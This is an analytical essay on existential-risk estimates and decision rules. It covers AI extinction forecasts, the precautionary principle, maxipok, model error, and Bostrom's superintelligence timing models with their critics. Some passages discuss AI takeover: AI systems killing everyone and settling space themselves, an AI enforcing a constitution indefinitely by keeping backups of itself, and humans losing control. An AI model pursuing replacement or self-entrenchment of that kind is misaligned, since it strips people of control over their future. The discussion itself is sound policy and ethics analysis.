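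Kauk asked 241 language models the same question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The median matches Ord's figure but does little to confirm it, since the models have probably learned from published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before the event began, their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Some prominent researchers also give high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. It also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind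 and OpenAI, who puts the risk at about 50% without giving a date.

A record of accurate forecasts might help to decide whom to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people who have predicted short-term events unusually well. The two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differed by roughly a factor of ten. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the groups did equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Nobody yet knows whether skill at such questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

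Experts and superforecasters are closer on lesser harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. An event of that size would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

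Critics conclude that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post about the search for a dependable estimate, argues that forecasters get almost no useful feedback and that small changes in a survey's wording produce very different answers. Its author believes that just one of their own comments shifted a forecasting community's estimate by about 10%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its last launch in 1986 without data from large statistical trials. It argues that decision-makers must use rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. It also dismisses the charge of Pascal's mugging, arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

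The reply is sound for decisions that would be the same at any plausible level of risk. A government that would fund AI safety research at a risk of 1% does not need to know whether the risk is 10%. But a funder is paying for the reduction in risk that a given programme would achieve, which may be tiny even when the risk is large. Surveys of total risk do not measure that reduction.

### Precaution without probabilities

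The precautionary principle seems to offer a way around unreliable numbers. It is a family of rules, some much stronger than others, for protecting against harms that science has not yet established. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a weak version, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments can still decline measures that cost too much.

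The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further. Under it, when an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, people should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead with it. The statement does not require the harm to be serious or the precaution to be cost-effective.

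Ord's argument needs little more than the Rio form of the precautionary principle, extended beyond the environment. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson attacks a much stronger rule, under which any possible catastrophe justifies a precaution, however improbable the catastrophe is. The rule has the same structure as Pascal's wager, with ruin in place of heaven, and the same weakness, because another possible catastrophe can justify the opposite action. In Manson's example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist regimes and a nuclear war. This is unlikely but possible, so the rule also justifies not cutting emissions.

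The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries some risk. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to protect patients from side effects also leaves them exposed to the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

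The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to save a narrower version of the principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would follow maximin, the worst-case rule that Bostrom rejects, only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes, which excludes both Manson's route from emissions cuts to nuclear war and Pascal's mugger. But officials need at least a rough sense of probability to decide which outcomes are realistic.

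Rendall (2017), in the workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, explicitly reintroduces probability. If the loss from a ruined planet were infinite, raising and cutting emissions would have the same expected loss, as in Pascal's wager. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so if raising emissions is a thousand times more likely to cause it than cutting them, the expected loss from raising them is a thousand times greater.

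Rendall also explains why it can be right to act on the less probable of two theories. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that your house burns down this year at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 1,000. You think the first has a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. Insurance that would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire costs $200. On the first adviser's figure alone it is worth only $50, but taking both into account it is worth

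(0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001) × $500,000 = $230,

so you should buy it. Rendall accepts a firm rule against gambling with humanity's survival, provided it covers only a few dangers, such as climate change and nuclear war, for which there is a well-understood mechanism and evidence that one course is more dangerous than another.

### Three rules and one choice

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A laboratory has engineered a soil microbe that would increase harvests and save ten million lives, but has a one in 1,000 chance of spreading out of control and killing everyone. Five years of testing and redesign would reduce that chance to one in a million, but two million people would die of hunger in the meantime. The government can also ban the microbe, which we assume for now carries no extinction risk. The last two columns show the expected lives saved or lost, first counting only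 the eight billion people now alive and then counting 10^16 future lives, as in Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate.

| Option | Lives saved | Chance of extinction | Expected result, 8 billion at stake | Expected result, 10^16 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | +2 million | −10 trillion |
| Test, then release | 8 million | 1 in a million | +8 million | −10 billion |
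| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three rules permits immediate release. A strong precautionary principle requires the ban, since even the redesigned microbe might kill everyone. Maxipok also favours the ban, because it gives the highest chance of avoiding catastrophe. Expected value favours testing and release if only present people count, but favours the ban if 10^16 lives are at stake, with the switch at eight trillion. In the simple model Thorstad uses to criticize Bostrom, a lasting risk of 20% per century leaves only five billion expected lives, so Thorstad could approve the tested microbe without rejecting Bostrom's ethics.

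Now suppose that testing reduces the chance of extinction to 10^-15. Even with 10^16 lives at stake, the expected loss is ten lives, against eight million saved. Expected value clearly favours release after testing. Maxipok, taken literally, still favours the ban, because it gives no weight to the eight million. It is a bad guide in this case, though Bostrom calls it only a rule of thumb.

The ban may also be dangerous. Suppose that without the microbe, famine leads to a war with a two-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If the tested microbe again carries a one-in-a-million risk, maxipok and expected value now both favor release after testing, whichever number of lives is at stake. The strong precautionary principle forbids all three options, as Sunstein predicts. Gardiner's restriction would bring back the ban if officials judged the war unrealistic, but the tested microbe's one-in-a-million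 risk is hardly more realistic than the war's two-in-a-million risk.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Probabilities as low as these usually come from a scientific argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequence that Bostrom later used. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. A report gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

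P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In Bostrom's one-in-a-billion example, the first term is about 10^-9 and the second is 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6, so the possibility of error accounts for nearly all the risk. If the reported risk had been 10%, the same possibility of error would hardly matter.

One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Their main examples come from particle physics, including a 1999 analysis that put the risk of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York converting the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. That argument took about thirty steps, so if each step had one chance in 10,000 of a mistake,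 the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival under natural cosmic rays, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and concluded that the risk was below 10^-12 per year.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 when discussing its safety. If the probability is that low, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physicists are wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster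 would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they see no good basis for assuming that.

Independent arguments can reduce the danger. If two separate safety arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The case for the Large Hadron Collider combined several such arguments. Ord and colleagues also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept reported risks at face value, the risk in the first example is still about 10^-7, a hundred times the reported figure.

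This might seem to help Pascal's mugger. If Pascal calculates a 10^-40 chance that the mugger will keep his promise, that calculation may also be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance that the mugger keeps his promise given a flaw is also one in 1,000, the overall chance rises to one in a million. That is far above the 10^-16 at which Pascal handed over his wallet.

But the formula does not require the second of those numbers. A flaw in a collider's safety argument leaves open a particular disaster that physicists already had some reason to consider. Pascal could be wrong about the world in countless ways, and the stranger is a magician who will pay in hardly any of them. Similarly, a lottery player can admit that the draw may be rigged and still give one ticket in a hundred million a chance of about 10^-8, because a cheat has no special reason to favour that ticket.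 Pascal may therefore assign a negligible probability, but to justify 10^-16 he has to believe that the chance that the mugger will pay is at most 10^-13 even if his own reasoning is flawed.

Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, since nobody can prove it won't. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance. This answer works for the pencil but less well for the mugger, who has promised to reward only one of the two choices. Hiller and Hasan's similar reply has the same problem. Even after allowing for model error, we still need some limit on how far enormous stakes may determine a decision.

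### The price of precaution

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) examines the same limit in public policy. He starts from the fact that a government can nearly always learn more about a danger before it acts. For ordinary risks, the need to decide eventually outweighs the value of more information. When the possible harm is the end of humanity, it is hard to say why another study or precaution would not be worthwhile. Each existential risk could then absorb all the time and money available.

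When the loss is finite, expected value limits how much it is worth spending to prevent it, but that limit can be absurdly high. If 10^16 lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10^14 lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, the cost of saving one with bed nets, that reduction is worth $5 × 10^17, or about four thousand years of the world's current economic output. If only the eight billion people now alive count, it is worth $400 billion. Maxipok sets no limit on spending, though its followers would have to stop before they made society too poor to protect itself.

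The mathematician Olle Häggström has replied to Munthe that advocates ask only for a moderate effort, and that existential risks are better supported by evidence than the threat of hell. Munthe finds the evidence threshold arbitrary and asks what justifies moderation when the advocates say so much is at stake. He is right about the moderation, but his comparison with hell is weaker. Eternal torment would be an infinite loss and extinction is a finite one, so better evidence can make a difference, as Rendall argues.

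Munthe offers two ways to limit how much is sacrificed for precaution. One is to define an absolute standard for a "good enough" option, beyond which further precaution becomes much harder to justify, though he admits that nobody has yet worked out this standard. The other, which he slightly prefers, is a practical one: governments should fix the end points in advance, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because people are reluctant to begin an open-ended project and reluctant to stop once they have begun. In the case of the microbe, the government would announce at the start that testing will last five years and how low the risk must be for release. After five years, it would decide on the evidence it had.

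## Two choices that test maxipok: a world government and the timing of superintelligence

Banning the microbe would lead to deaths now but leave the long-term future as good as before. Other precautions would change what kind of civilization survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses an example of such a precaution to argue against maxipok.

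### A safer but worse future

In the example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also make the world permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of civilization at all future times by 5%.

The paper splits the effect of an action x into two parts. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they do avoid it. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for a baseline in which people do nothing useful. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action changes the expected value of the future by

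(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good a surviving future is. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, the result is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Maxipok ignores the second term, so it favours the world government, which is the worse option. Maxipok's defenders cannot count the authoritarian turn as an existential catastrophe, because the definition requires a drastic loss and a 5% loss is not drastic.

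With these numbers, the world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is lower, at one in 30, or about 3.3%. However, the example compares a permanent harm with only one century of danger. If bioterrorism carried a 1% risk in every century and the world government kept preventing it, the cumulative risk avoided would pass 5% in the sixth century, and over a very long future the world government would be much better. The example refutes maxipok as a strict rule, but only for dangers that would soon pass anyway.

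### Are futures all or nothing?

Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for a strict version of this assumption, which holds that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, whatever people do.

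Maxipok would give the right answer if Dichotomy were true. A world government could then lower the average value of surviving futures by 5% only by making about one in twenty of them nearly worthless, rather than by making every one 5% worse. Those nearly worthless futures would count as existential catastrophes. The chance of an OK outcome would be about 95% with the world government and 99% without it, so maxipok would reject it.

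One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. A subtler version of the argument is that people with a galaxy's worth of resources would have little left to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good would direct most of their spending. But people competing to be the richest could use up any amount of resources, and others, sincerely trying to do good, might spend a galaxy's worth on temples to the wrong god.

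Another argument assumes that value is capped, an idea that came up earlier as an answer to fanaticism. If a hundred billion free and happy people are already close to the cap, most surviving futures are about equally good. But the cap would have to be low enough for most futures to reach it and high enough that the present world has not. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that badness has a similar limit, since ten times as many beings in torment seems roughly ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then vary enormously in value. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, even a tiny chance that someone fills them with suffering could make human survival bad in expectation. Anyone who accepted that would have reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

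Dichotomy might also hold if the best uses of resources are at least a thousand times better than almost all others. Any future not devoted to those uses would then be nearly worthless compared with one that was. The evidence for such a gap is thin. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that extremes can be very far from the ordinary. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

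The paper takes no position on this claim but denies that it would establish Dichotomy, because different groups may divide the universe. If a group that uses resources in the best way holds 30% of the star systems, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising its share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. One reader objected that if a vast number of groups share the universe, their differences will average out and the total value will be hard to influence. That is plausible if the groups develop independently, but less so if they all start from the same constitution.

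Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, since someone who gives weight to both all-or-nothing and gradual forecasts should expect some futures in between. But the possibility that Dichotomy is true could still dominate the expected value if the best futures would be far better in that case. The paper replies that the same reasoning would give even more weight to ever more extreme hypotheses, which is fanaticism again.

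A defender of maxipok could drop Dichotomy and argue that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, while empires and ideologies fade. According to the paper, the chance that some values or institutions will become permanent this century is at least as high as the chance of extinction. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping backups of itself and checking each copy for changes. Settlers might also be able to hold a star system against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could last.

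### What a rule of thumb has to do

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that a heuristic, or rule of thumb, cannot be false. It should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow. *Beyond Existential Risk* instead argues against the precise and demanding claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but not necessarily to discredit a heuristic.

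The commenter also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most permanent changes that make the future predictably worse leave it with less than a tenth of its value, and so already count as existential catastrophes. Another participant pointed out that rival governments could agree not to end the world much more easily than agree on which values to make permanent.

These are good reasons to keep maxipok for choices such as how much to spend on vaccines, which hardly affect the character of a surviving civilization. They do not justify using it to evaluate a world government, because that proposal includes a permanent change in institutions, so the second term of the formula is too important to leave out. The paper proposes that altruists focus more broadly on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

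### Ten million years for one percentage point

Maxipok can also conflict with speed. In a 2003 essay on "astronomical waste", Bostrom estimated how much humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If minds can run on computers, the figure is about 10^29.

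Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of space settlement only by years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 10^-8, the same reduction as in Bostrom's Earth-bound example. He told utilitarians who count all future lives to make reducing existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four".

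The essay noted that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which here means judging a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. Those people benefit from a great future only if they live to see it, so delay is much worse on this view.

### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies for AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too.

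His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

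The result depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve life. If it extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%.

People could also launch later, after making the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, each year of waiting exposes people to the ordinary risk of death while safety research lowers the risk from AI by a constant percentage. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the AI risk declines. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the AI risk has fallen to

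(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

For a risk that falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
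| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait before launching superintelligence is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

Further versions adjust these waits. People who care less about the distant future, or who value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, should usually wait longer. A better quality of life after launch favours launching sooner. Giving priority to the worst off does too, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A breakthrough against ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would make longer delays attractive.

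The most important change is to allow for safety research speeding up once the system exists. Researchers could then test it and use it in their work, although progress would slow again after they solved the easier problems. In many scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he recommends basing the length of the pause on the results.

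He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. For reasons like these, he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### How much the choice of ethics matters

The paper does not retract maxipok, because Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, for later work. In the online discussion, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may deserve some weight alongside others.

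The two views can give very different answers from the same forecast. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In the model, launching superintelligence after about nine years, at a risk of 32%, would maximize the life expectancy of people now alive. One critic proposed testing a case in which people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. They could then wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

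If we give a billion-year future its full weight and assume that superintelligence would end all other existential risks, which amount to 0.1% a year until then, the best delay before superintelligence is about 64 years. By then, the risk from AI is about 2%. Without other existential risks, the best delay would be about 330 years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to study this question first, when the impersonal analysis may come too late. Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the discussion that philosophers routinely work out what follows from views they do not fully hold, and that he had previously written mostly from the impersonal view. He also thinks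 that governments are closer to caring only about their living citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever exist.

Häggström also objects that the models leave out much of what living people want. Many care about what happens after their deaths, and he expects that most would turn down living to 1,000 if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom argues that some people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out others' wish to save their grandparents, but that covers only relatives who are already alive. A person-affecting view that respected people's actual preferences could be much more cautious than one that counts years of healthy life.

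Consent is a further problem. Häggström would require the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom does not discuss such a requirement. Calculating average life expectancy cannot replace this consent, especially when the old and the young have different interests in when it is built.

Another critic argued that the simplest model would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. The critic answered that for anyone who cares at all about future generations, a 97%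 chance of extinction is even worse than the massacre, because the survivors of the massacre could rebuild.

Several commenters complained that the paper neglects other ways to save people alive today, such as research into ageing or preserving brains after death. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer, but noted that ageing research has been slow and almost nobody signs up for preservation.

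### If AI replaces humanity

People who give full weight to future generations might still favour speed if they thought an AI takeover would leave the long-term future intact. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that Bostrom's 2003 reasoning applies to an asteroid that ends all intelligent life, but not to AI systems that kill everyone and then settle space themselves. He calls the second case a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for eight billion people, and he would weigh it against the lives faster medical progress could save.

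Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both judgments follow from counting only present lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, at most 62 million people would die because of a one-year delay, while cutting the risk by ten points would save an expected 800 million. A ten-year delay would lead to up to 620 million deaths, while cutting the risk by one point would save an expected 80 million people. These death tolls are calculated as if superintelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, which is far too optimistic, since new treatments take years to test and distribute.

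The larger claim, that replacement is not an astronomical loss, depends on what the AI civilization would be like. Bostrom's definition of humanity includes all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so replacement by a flourishing AI civilization need not be an existential catastrophe, though replacement by one that produced almost nothing of value would be. A commenter called Denkenberger replied to Barnett that the two futures are very unlikely to be equally good, and that even a small difference between them would be enormous on this scale.

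Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, and so make only a brief difference. Denkenberger thought that eventual loss of control was likely, but not certain. Suppose 10^23 future lives are at stake, an AI civilization would be 10% less valuable than a human one, and preventing a takeover has a 1% chance of securing human control for good. Preventing it would still be worth 10^20 lives in expectation. Barnett could avoid this result by holding that an AI civilization is as likely to be better as worse, but he would need an argument about AI minds and values, not just the fact that AIs would survive.

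Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer, because aircraft, cars and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use. This is a strong reason to deploy systems whose failures humanity can survive, but a much weaker reason to deploy one that might kill everyone, because, as Ord points out, there would be no second chance.

### When haste and delay can both kill

Here a strong precautionary principle again forbids every option, both building superintelligence and waiting. Maximin gives no guidance either, since everyone might die in both cases.

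A rule that allows progress under certain conditions can avoid this deadlock. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post signed by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future.

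Like the Wingspread Statement, the proposal puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Unlike a ban, it lets them continue once they have met that burden. It could also put the checks near the point where Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful, when researchers already have the new system.

The proposal still needs a standard for adequate safeguards, and people with different ethics will set it differently. If the risk from AI is falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model for existing people is when that risk has fallen to 19%. Someone who gives full weight to a billion-year future, and again expects other existential risks of 0.1% a year, would wait until the risk from AI was just below 1%.

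Laboratories also have to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures and published the figures for Anthropic, which he co-founded. But he argues that loss misses much of what later training adds and is easy to game, and that basing limits on it would encourage laboratories to rely more on later training. Bostrom had foreseen this kind of difficulty with a rule allowing deployment only after developers met safety standards. He thought such a rule might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the criteria would be hard to specify precisely enough.
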